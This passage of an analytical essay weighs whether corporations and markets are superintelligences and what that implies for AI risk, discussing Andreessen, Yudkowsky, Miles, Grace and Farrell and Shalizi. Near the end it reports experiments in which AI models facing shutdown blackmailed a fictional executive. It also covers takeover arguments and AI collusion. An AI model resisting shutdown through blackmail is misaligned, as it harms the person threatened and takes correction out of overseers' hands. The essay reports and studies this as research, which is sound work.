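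Some of Andreessen's own examples owe less to profit than he suggests. The Green Revolution, which he credits with solving starvation, grew out of crop research that charitable foundations and governments paid for. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but he thinks people have to choose which technologies to develop because "maximize profit" won't find the good directions automatically. If he is right, part of the credit for technology's past benefits belongs to the people who made those choices.

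### When the machine needs fewer people

The most damaging reply is that the market built this record while firms needed human workers and customers. Employers had to pay people because they couldn't produce without them, and firms then competed for those wages. The record doesn't show how people would fare if nobody needed their work.

Andreessen thinks the question can't arise, because comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". David Ricardo's principle is that even someone who is best at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest. It implies that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't set a minimum price. If a machine can do a clerk's daily work for ten cents, no employer who can rent the machine will pay her more than that for the same work, so she may have a job and still be unable to live on it.

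A worker's wage could stay high if machine time were scarce, because machines busy with more valuable work would be expensive to hire. But Andreessen wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", which would remove that scarcity. He can answer that goods would also become as cheap as pencils, so a tiny wage would buy a lot. That is reasonable for things machines can make more of, but less reassuring for land, which people need to live on and machine owners may want for other purposes.

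Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that in the spring of 2026 Andreessen was still calling stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicting a boom. A month later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a bot never gets drunk or sick and "Never files HR complaints". The remarks are compatible, since he was describing programmers who each supervise thousands of bots and work longer hours than before. But employers shared the gains partly because workers could complain or quit.

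### The laboratories ask to slow down

Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode. Verdon still opposes slowing down, and in his July interview with Hsu he gave an argument that doesn't depend on any of the three claims. He said that to stop AI everywhere, a government would have to police "every ounce of compute" on the planet. Such centralised power, he argued, would attract the people least fit to hold it, and whoever captured it would control everything. He wants many competing AI systems and open-source models instead.

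This argument is about the downsides of one remedy, so someone could accept it and still think capitalism is badly misaligned. It is his best argument, but it counts most against a permanent worldwide ban and much less against temporary or partial limits.

It also led him to criticize Anthropic, an AI company that emphasizes safety, for trying to build a single dominant AI, which he said is "not what the market wants". But private investors finance Anthropic and customers pay for its models. If markets reveal what people want, then people want what Anthropic is doing. Verdon must accept either that a market can fund something dangerous or that Anthropic is less dangerous than he says.

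On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI labs to slow down. According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In July, Verdon had praised Musk's plans as "straight up e/acc gospel".

Several of the best-known objections came from people who don't speak for e/acc. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the large laboratories a cartel, which resembles Verdon's complaint about concentrated power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told the laboratories that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he also thought Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models were really dangerous.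 His objection assumes that companies can stop, which contradicts the futility claim. President Trump's objection, that the United States must not lose its lead over China, is closer to Verdon's "accelerate or die".

Ten days after Amodei's essay, Rao (2026) defended pacing in accelerationist terms in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Even someone who accepts the growth claim could agree, because a disaster that led governments to ban the most capable models would probably reduce growth more than a period of caution would.

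## How far corporations and markets exceed human intelligence

Verdon and Andreessen agree with the critics that capitalism has superhuman ability, but many AI safety researchers accept this only for certain tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most detailed case for this narrower view on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found. He takes a list of abilities that would make an AI dangerous and asks which of them a corporation has. He avoids asking whether corporations are intelligent in general because almost anything could meet a vague enough standard.

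### Work that people can and can't divide

Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky thinks corporations do best at tasks that people can split up, and he calls them strongly superhuman at these. His example, like Stross's, is a Boeing airliner. Other tasks, such as playing the board game Go, can't be split up this way. He imagines a company of Microsoft's size playing in 2010, when the best human players still beat computers. The company could find its strongest player, but it wouldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

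He also cites a real game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They chose each move by vote, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The game was closer than this suggests. The voters had a day for each move and four young experts to advise them. One of the four, Irina Krush, kept a record of the variations analysed on the game's forum, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. Computer analysis later showed that the position after 50 moves was a draw with best play. On move 54 the voters followed Krush's advice and made a losing move, although another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended one that would have kept the draw. Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had been reading the forum.

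A larger crowd did better in 2025, when an online team of 143,000 players with five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The team came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on move five, but Carlsen said that after the opening "they didn't give me a single chance". The year before, a similar crowd of about 70,000 had lost to Viswanathan Anand (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*).

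A well-advised crowd can therefore play about as well as the best individual and far better than its average member. None of these games shows that a crowd can play better than every human, as a chess program on an ordinary phone now can.

### The best of a thousand ideas

Robert Miles has a simple model of tasks that a group can't divide but everyone can suggest ideas for. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Each of the n members suggests one idea, and the group uses the best. Its expected score is 100 + 20 × e(n), where e(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

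| People | Expected best idea if ideas are independent | Expected best idea if ideas correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 |

The first hundred people add 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. The last column is more realistic for a company, where people have similar training and read the same reports.

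In this model, a thousand people with independent ideas do no better than one person with a thousand fresh attempts. A single person would have an idea that scores at least 165 about once in 1,700 tries. If a mind's average idea scored 165, with the same spread, the best of ten of its ideas would score about 196, roughly as good as the best from a million people.

How quickly the returns diminish depends on the assumption of a bell curve. The value of inventions and start-ups seems to be much more unequal, with a few worth more than all the rest together. If value instead follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a common model of such inequality, the best of a thousand ideas is expected to be worth about 28 times the average idea, instead of 1.65 times. Large groups could then be far more capable than Miles's model implies, though every idea would still be one that some person could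 have.

The group also has to recognize which idea is best. Miles assumes in his model that it always can, but the vote on move 54 shows that it may not. If the leaders' ranking of ideas correlates at 0.5 with their true quality, the idea they pick from a thousand independent ones has an expected score of only 132. A perfect judge would do as well with a dozen ideas. Miles gives the example of the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have made that move, because the people in charge would have turned it down even if an employee had suggested it.

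Companies can get around this limit when they can test an idea. Nobody has to understand why a drug works if a trial shows that it does. But tests can be expensive, as in Miles's example of a rocket that explodes. Some decisions, such as whether to merge, can't be tested in advance.

Markets have an advantage over firms because they depend less on any one decision-maker. An inventor whose employer rejects an idea can take it to a rival or look for an investor, and only one of them has to say yes. Customers then test the idea, although this may take years and many bankruptcies.

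### Speed, self-improvement and strategy

Yudkowsky writes that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them. Miles qualifies this by distinguishing throughput, which is how much work gets done in a given time, from latency, which is how long a single item takes from start to finish. Corporations have high throughput but also high latency. They can process millions of insurance claims a year, but nobody in them can think faster than a person, and approval from several departments takes longer than one person's decision.

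Most large jobs include some steps that people have to take in order. If those steps make up a tenth of the work, a thousand people can finish only about ten times faster than one person, because that tenth takes as long as before. An AI running on faster hardware could speed up that tenth too. Miles thinks governments can control corporations largely because corporations react slowly.

Corporations also do little to improve their own thinking, according to Yudkowsky. They consist almost entirely of human brains, which they can't redesign, and attempts to reform how they make decisions often produce more bureaucracy. He says very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and he suspects the results embarrass managers.

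Some companies do run prediction markets. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* is by the person who built Google's current one in 2020. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, and found that their forecasts had a mean squared error as much as a quarter lower than those of the companies' own experts. If the markets work this well and most firms still don't use them, Yudkowsky's point is stronger.

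The post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* takes the opposite view, arguing that an organization includes its computers as well as its staff, so it can increase its cognitive power by buying more machines and paying for AI research. This argument has become stronger as companies have started using AI, but the improvement comes from the machines, whereas Yudkowsky and Miles were asking what groups of people can do.

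The writer also argues that only skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, so a company needn't be able to compose music to be superintelligent. By that standard Deep Blue would be a superintelligence, though Bostrom denied that it was one. Commenters cited the physicist Geoffrey West's research, which suggests that cities produce more per person as they grow, while companies produce less.

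Yudkowsky's list also includes unpredictability. He calls an agent Vingean-unpredictable, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, if predicting its exact moves would take as much intelligence as it has. He considers corporations generally predictable because they consist of people, except for a company whose researchers know of an effect unknown to outsiders, such as a new way for a drug to act.

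He is most dismissive of corporate strategy. He calls an agent instrumentally efficient if nobody can find a better way to reach its goal than the one it has chosen. He says that no known method of combining many people's strategic judgment meets this standard, and that corporations are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". Kodak is a familiar example. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, but the company relied on film for too long and went bankrupt in 2012.

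Yudkowsky offers no measurements to support this, and hindsight makes such stories easy to find. Engineers who were right about the future had colleagues who were confidently wrong, and the directors had no sure way to tell them apart. But Yudkowsky needs to show only that somebody could have chosen better, and a few clear cases are enough for that, because a company that always chose strategies no human could improve on wouldn't produce any.

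### Prices as forecasts

Yudkowsky makes an exception for share prices. He calls an estimate epistemically efficient if people can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. Corporations' own estimates often fail this test, but he thinks the prices of large companies' shares pass it. If traders know a share is worth more than its price, they can profit by buying it, and their buying raises the price until the opportunity is gone. He adds that a company's share price often drops after the company does something stupid, so investors sometimes judge a plan better than the directors who approved it.

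The best-known example of quick judgment by a market followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) found that shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had fallen by almost 12 per cent by the end of the day. Shares in the other three main shuttle contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell, had fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed the seals on Thiokol's boosters.

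The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) suggests a simpler explanation for the fall in Thiokol's share price, that the company depended more on shuttle revenue than the other contractors did. NASA provided 18 per cent of Thiokol's sales and between 9 and 12 per cent of the others'. Maloney and Mulherin had considered this difference and calculated that it would explain a fall of about 4.5 per cent. The actual fall reduced the company's value by about $200 million, close to their rough estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it.

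Maloney and Mulherin also say that the market seemed to have singled out Thiokol within minutes, which is harder to accept. The price falls alone don't show it, since Thiokol was down 6 per cent when trading in it resumed at 12:36, while Martin Marietta had been down 8.5 per cent at its lowest. Their main evidence is that so many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in it, but not in the others, 13 minutes after the explosion. An earlier study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, says only that the market identified Thiokol "within days".

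Thiokol's engineers already knew about the seals and had advised against launching that morning because of the cold. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported trades by company insiders that day and couldn't establish how the information reached the price. If it came from the engineers, the price only reflected what a few people already knew. Hardly anyone understood the result, since only one newspaper reported the difference between the four share prices, and several analysts later thought Thiokol's fall was overdone. The commission explained what had gone wrong and how to fix it, which a share price couldn't do. This is also a single case, and people remember it because the market was right.

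### Betting against the experts

Prediction markets are a better test because they produce many forecasts that researchers can check. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent.

The early evidence came from elections. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, with 964 polls from five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74 per cent of the time. But a poll measures how people would vote when it is taken, so a good forecaster should be able to improve on it.

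Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, made a harder comparison, between markets and the statistical models that turn polls into forecasts. They scored each forecast of the 2024 presidential election by the squared gap between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. The markets without tight limits on bets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the models between 0.241 and 0.252. But in 24 races for the House of Representatives with little money bet, the model from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the exchange Kalshi, which had supplied much of the study's data.

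A national election is one event, and a forecaster who leaned towards Donald Trump all month would have scored well whether through knowledge or luck. How the platforms rank also depends on the measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a comparison by Clinton and Huang based on the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. Kalshi reached 78 per cent and the larger Polymarket 67 per cent, but PredictIt, which caps bets at a low level, beat both. On Crane and Strumpf's measure, PredictIt did worse than the uncapped markets.

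Weather betting provides much more data. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) studied bets on the next day's highest temperature in seven American cities, with 7,590 daily results. An hour after betting opened, the market's typical error was 2.4°F, while the best public forecast's was 2.7°F, about 10 per cent higher. Traders can read all the public forecasts before they bet, however, and when Crosier combined those forecasts in the statistically best way, the market's advantage shrank to 3 or 4 per cent. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining public forecasts, which a competent statistician could do alone.

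Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, found that the prediction market Kalshi forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate about 150 days ahead roughly as well as professional forecasters did. It also matched them on unemployment and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, and did better than they did on headline inflation.

Other ways of combining opinions can work as well as betting. In forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence agency began sponsoring in 2011, averages of predictions that gave more weight to people with good records did at least as well as a prediction market.

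Markets also combine fewer minds than their size suggests. Gomez, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, writes that about 3 per cent of accounts make steady profits and do most to move prices towards the truth. Their profits come from everyone else's losses. According to The Jerusalem Post, the finding is based on data from 1.72 million accounts and almost 99,000 events. Crane and Strumpf likewise found that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the money on Kalshi's election markets.

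A market is therefore more like the company that finds its best Go player than like a giant brain. But in a market no manager has to identify the best forecasters, because good forecasters gain money to bet with and bad ones lose it.

Prediction markets work poorly for distant events. Someone who is sure that an event will happen within ten years can buy a contract at 95 cents and eventually collect a dollar, a return of about half a per cent a year. A savings account would usually pay more, so few people would bother to correct the price. Many of the questions that matter most to a strategist are about distant events, including what will happen to the climate or to AI.

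### Trading faster than thought

Automated trading removes the limit that Miles put on corporations, since programs buy and sell in millionths of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations* pointed out that the speed of light already limited such systems. Trading firms have built chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New York because the signals arrive a few thousandths of a second sooner than through glass fibre.

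But the programs do one narrow job, and their speed doesn't make them accurate. On 6 May 2010 American share indexes fell by a further 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although nothing had happened to the companies to justify either movement. Most of the economy also changes much more slowly than prices do. For example, it takes a decade or more to open a new copper mine, even though the price of copper can jump in a second.

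### Which of Bostrom's forms fits

AISafety.info says corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms, and are not speed or quality superintelligences. The evidence supports this, but a corporation greatly outperforms the best individuals only on work that many people can divide among themselves, and it may be worse at strategy than its own best people.

Markets are also collective, but in a different way from corporations. Their prices are often more accurate than the estimates of nearly all their participants, and an idea that every large company has rejected can still succeed in a market. But markets beat the best experts only on certain kinds of question, and in most tests only modestly. Automated trading is fast enough to meet Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence, but the range of things it can do is too narrow.

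The world economy is the strongest candidate for the collective form of superintelligence. No one person could make a smartphone from ore and sand, and the economy makes more than a billion a year. It far exceeds any individual at work that people can divide, such as manufacturing phones or designing an airliner. But there is no comparable evidence that the economy as a whole is better than a person at planning, or at noticing that a plan has gone wrong.

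No company or market made of people is a quality superintelligence, because at best it can find the rare good ideas that somebody in it has already had.

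## The argument that AI should worry us no more than corporations do

Firms and economies already outdo every individual at some kinds of work, and people have lived among them for centuries. Some writers infer that a superhuman AI needn't be a catastrophe either. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, uses corporations to show a gap in a common argument for catastrophe. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think that large language models belong to the same family as markets and bureaucracies, and that people who fear a machine uprising fear the wrong thing.

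### The case for catastrophe, rewritten for corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out what she takes to be the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in that argument.

| Step | For AI systems | For corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and training tends to produce them. | A corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour pays. |
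| Bad goals | Its goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to give it human values. | Nobody knows how to give a corporation human values either. One that only maximizes revenue may seem useful until it has enough influence to harm society openly. |
| Power | Such systems could take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering resources. | Corporations have more ability and resources than the average person, so they could do the same. |

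Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument about AI don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think the argument needs them. One is the claim about training, which has a fair substitute, since investors favour firms that pursue returns much as training favours systems that score well.

If the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe were sound, we should also expect corporations to ruin the world. They cause real problems, as Grace says, but hardly anyone expects them to kill us all. An argument that leads to a false conclusion about a similar case must have a false premise or be missing one it needs.

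Other parts of Grace's essay suggest why powerful systems with goals of their own might leave us alive. Control of the universe would help with almost any goal if getting it took no effort. Grace says it would even help her find romance, but it is so hard to get that nobody considers it for that purpose. She imagines AI systems trying to maximize Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People might buy far too much from Amazon, but murdering everybody would never be the best way to sell more.

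She also doubts that people get their power from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans, because the American draws on what millions of other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore gain more by working within the economy, as corporations do to get rich, than by trying to build a rival one.

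Grace doesn't conclude that AI is safe. She allows that there may be reasons why corporations haven't destroyed the world. They are made of people, who can restrain them somewhat, and they may not be smart or coherent enough. But then the case for AI catastrophe has to include these reasons, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Overall, she thought in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

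### The missing premise

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied to Grace that autumn and supplied the kind of premise she had asked for. They argued that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It employs a small share of the world's people, who only partly share its aims and spend a lot of effort coordinating with one another. AI systems can keep getting more capable, and Jenner and Treutlein expect that they will, because people want things that are hard to achieve. For example, if one political party has an AI that is very good at placing advertisements, its opponents need a better one to win. Jenner and Treutlein argue that people will at some point ask for things that are harder to achieve than disempowering humanity.

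This answers Grace's challenge. Her version of the argument was about systems somewhat more capable than the best human, and this one is about whatever developers build after that. The history of corporations can neither refute nor support the new premise, because no corporation has ever been able to grow in this way. The argument now depends on a forecast about AI.

A commenter on their reply objected that an AI would need more and more ability to take over, because people will have other AI systems to help them. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern army could do it with far fewer. Yet no single soldier today can seize even a small city, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. Plotters also have trouble trusting one another, which is one reason coups often fail. The disagreement is then about whether AI systems would find it easier to conspire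 than soldiers do, especially if many of them were copies of one another. One of the two researchers thought such collusion would become likely at some point.

Yudkowsky's page on Arbital argues that the people who make up a corporation restrain it. Tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, but their staff would still object to being turned into paperclips. An executive who had a rival company's chief killed would face prison, while most of the benefit would go to the shareholders. So even a ruthless company has trouble finding people to carry out its worst options. An AI pursuing a single objective might not have this internal resistance.

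### Governments and their weapons

Corporations may be the wrong test of how much AI should worry us, because the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. In the mid-1980s governments held more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, and they still hold about 12,000. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

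Grace's rewritten argument no longer reaches an absurd conclusion if "government" replaces "corporation". Governments have goals that often differ from what their people need, and some have seized great power and done terrible things with it. They have also built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity within a day. They haven't used one in war since 1945, but few people would say the risk was negligible.

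Governments are also part of the reason corporations haven't done more harm, since they don't let companies own nuclear weapons. The East India Company, which held the powers of a state, was more dangerous. It ruled Bengal during the famine of 1770, which killed millions of people by most estimates, and it kept collecting its land tax. Most of the corporations Grace has in mind are subject to a government's laws.

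The same distinction applies to AI, according to an optimistic essay from Edge. In its account, superintelligent corporations will probably play by the rules of capitalist society, but superintelligent governments would be much more hazardous because governments write their own laws and compete by means such as taxation and war.

Precedents can therefore support worry as easily as comfort. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. Such a list can show that a type of failure is possible but not how likely it is, because the author chose the cases for their resemblance to the failure.

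### Who is left to cite the record

Grace's argument relies on the fact that corporations haven't destroyed the world. But however dangerous a society's institutions are, anyone alive to look back on their record will find that they haven't yet killed everybody.

Even without this problem, eighty years of survival would be weak evidence that the yearly risk was low. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 1 per cent, the chance of surviving eighty years would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the yearly chance had been 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving would be about 92 per cent. Our survival is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it should shift our opinion only a little towards that risk.

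According to the survivorship argument, our survival shouldn't shift our opinion, because we could only have observed survival. Philosophers disagree about this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but it would be odd for him to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. If Leslie is right, our survival should shift our opinion somewhat.

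The survivorship problem also applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. If corporations had been close to destroying humanity, we would expect some of them to have killed a tenth of it by now, and the survivors would remember. Thousands of large companies have operated over two centuries, and nothing like that has happened. The survivorship point is therefore a weak reply to Grace about corporations. It is a better reply to someone who isn't worried about nuclear weapons because there has been no nuclear war, since the first full-scale one might leave no survivors.

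### The Singularity as a past event

Shalizi and Farrell also reach a reassuring conclusion, but they do it by saying what AI is rather than by testing an argument about it. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi wrote that the Singularity, a moment when technology starts changing too fast for anyone to foresee the results, has already happened. He said it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918.

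Shalizi argues that everything people expect of a Singularity already happened in the nineteenth century. Technology grew unpredictably and transformed human life. The market and modern bureaucracy emerged as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, with an "implacable drive" to expand. He chose "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human. He thinks these systems calculate ceaselessly but are not intelligent in our sense, which puts him close to the weak reading of the claim that capitalism has an objective.

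Thirteen years later he and Farrell applied the idea to chatbots in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi 2023), an essay for *The Economist*. They began with an internet joke that draws a language model as a shoggoth, one of the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that serve an alien race and then rebel against it. The joke suggests that something similar is hiding behind the chatbot's friendly manner. Farrell and Shalizi agreed that language models are shoggoths, but argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older and larger ones.

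Farrell (2023) explains in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay, that each of these things condenses more knowledge than any person could hold into something people can use, and loses information in the process. Prices do this for markets, as Hayek argued. Officials replace the details of people's lives with categories on a form, and opinion polls reduce the views of millions to a few percentages.

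*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) concludes that language models are more like print, markets or library catalogues than like minds. In its example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

Farrell says that anyone who properly understands this will "stop worrying about the Singularity", because machine learning systems will not rise up against us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. In his account, those older systems made modern life possible but also crushed people who got in their way. The *Economist* essay, quoted in DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, says that we "eke out freedom by setting one against another".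 For example, democracy holds officials to account, and officials curb the excesses of markets. The question is how AI will change that balance.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) use the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago to illustrate the kind of harm they expect from AI. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix poor grain with just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, and they kept the difference. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organize against a scheme that looked like a technicality. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that AI will hurt people in similar ways, and that the victims will have even more trouble explaining how.

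A policy paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats markets, bureaucracies and machines as forms of artificial intelligence. Its aim is to draw practical lessons for governing machines from experience with markets and bureaucracies, which is compatible with worrying about superintelligence.

### Does a precedent make AI harmless?

The argument is that we already live with superintelligences called corporations, so a real one would be no more dangerous. Arbital calls this inference the "precedented therefore harmless" version of the harmless supernova fallacy. Hydrogen bombs release energy by fusing light elements, as stars do, and governments have so far managed to control the bombs. It doesn't follow that governments could control a supernova, because two things can share a mechanism but differ so much in scale that methods for controlling one are useless against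 the other.

The label fits people who cite Grace's argument as proof that AI is safe, but not Grace, who claimed only that the usual case for AI risk was incomplete. It fits Farrell and Shalizi only in part, because they deny that a language model is the sort of thing that could rebel, rather than placing AI on the same scale as corporations and assuming it is equally manageable. A critic has to answer that denial by looking at what the models do. Arbital also objects to calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

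Shalizi himself mentions a difference that weakens this reassurance. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a note on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he writes that markets and states don't merely take in the products of human intelligence, but "actually run on human beings". Language models take in what people have written and run on computers. Markets and states need people, which may be why we have survived them, but a program needs only electricity and somebody or something to maintain its computer.

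His 2026 paper with Farrell also contains a good reason not to be reassured by comparisons between AI and older institutions. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, so the central government took grain that the peasants needed, and more than 30 million people starved. Nobody intended this, and the bureaucracy didn't rise up against anyone. Even if AI turned out to be no worse than that, we should still worry about it a great deal.

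### Language models become agents

Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors accepted that an artificial system could in principle perceive a changing world, revise its picture of it and set itself new goals, as people do. They said that how to handle such systems would be a separate question. But in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from this, and that making language models larger wouldn't change it.

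That August, Farrell repeated the view in a post quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). He granted that the models had "certainly improved on various metrics", but noted that even Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had started to play down talk of human-level AI. Altman's tone was a poor guide, since thirteen months later he backed Amodei's call for the leading laboratories to slow down.

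Companies now sell language models as agents that can work for hours at a time, writing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again until it works. Unlike a library catalogue, such a system steers towards an outcome, so it is at least an optimizer. Companies have competed to build these agents, contrary to a scenario Grace had sketched in which there was little pressure to build goal-directed AI. In that scenario, most customers would want systems that turn an input into an output, as the early GPT models did, and companies could easily avoid building agents.

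*AI as Social Technology* still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It says that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", because the optimizing happens in training, when software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The distinction is real, but training could still produce models that pursue goals, just as natural selection produced animals that do.

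Some tests have found AI models acting against the people they work for. In experiments published in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave sixteen leading models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account. In one experiment, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But blackmail to avoid a shutdown is hard to compare to the way market prices or bureaucratic forms work.

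A defender can say that the model was imitating stories about treacherous machines, which would fit the view that it recombines what people have written. That may well be true, but the executive would receive the same threat whether the model wanted to survive or had only learned how characters who want to survive behave.

Other evidence makes AI look more like a corporation. Farrell and Shalizi cite a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues for the finding that models tend to become less coherent the longer they reason, and that making models larger doesn't readily fix this. They also report that Elon Musk's project to cut the American government gave AI agents open-ended tasks, which the agents often did very badly. Grace suggested incoherence as one reason corporations haven't destroyed the world, so on this point the comparison has become stronger. An incoherent system is less likely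 to carry out a long plan against its makers, but it can still do a lot of damage without anyone planning it, as happened in the Chinese famine.

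## Whether corporations pursue profit as a goal

Grace suggested that corporations may be too incoherent to ruin the world, while Stross and many left critics think they pursue profit relentlessly. Both views assume that a corporation can have a goal. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that it can. He starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation gathers information, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and reports, but most in the minds and skills of its staff. It also reasons, for example when colleagues check an employee's proposal against the company's priorities before anyone acts on it.

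The textbook definition of an agent is easy to meet, since even a thermostat senses and acts. Kuipers's more interesting claim is that a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful members. He argues that Apple couldn't have fired its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985 if the two had been the same agent. In fact, the board removed Jobs from running the Macintosh division, and he resigned a few months later. In his slides, Kuipers adds that Apple brought Jobs back in 1997 and carried on after he died in 2011.

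The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that Apple wanted anything. One could say that John Sculley, the chief executive, wanted Jobs out and won over the board. Kuipers accepts this description but replies that corporations make decisions through such struggles among managers, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does. But Sculley, unlike a neuron, had plans of his own. To attribute the decision to Apple, we need some reason to think that a company's aims can differ from those of whichever managers win.

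### A view that no member holds

List and Pettit's theory of group agency offers such a reason. Suppose a board of three directors will build a factory only if demand is going to grow (P) and the bank will lend at an affordable rate (Q). They vote as follows:

| Director | P: demand will grow | Q: the loan is affordable | P and Q: build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
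| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

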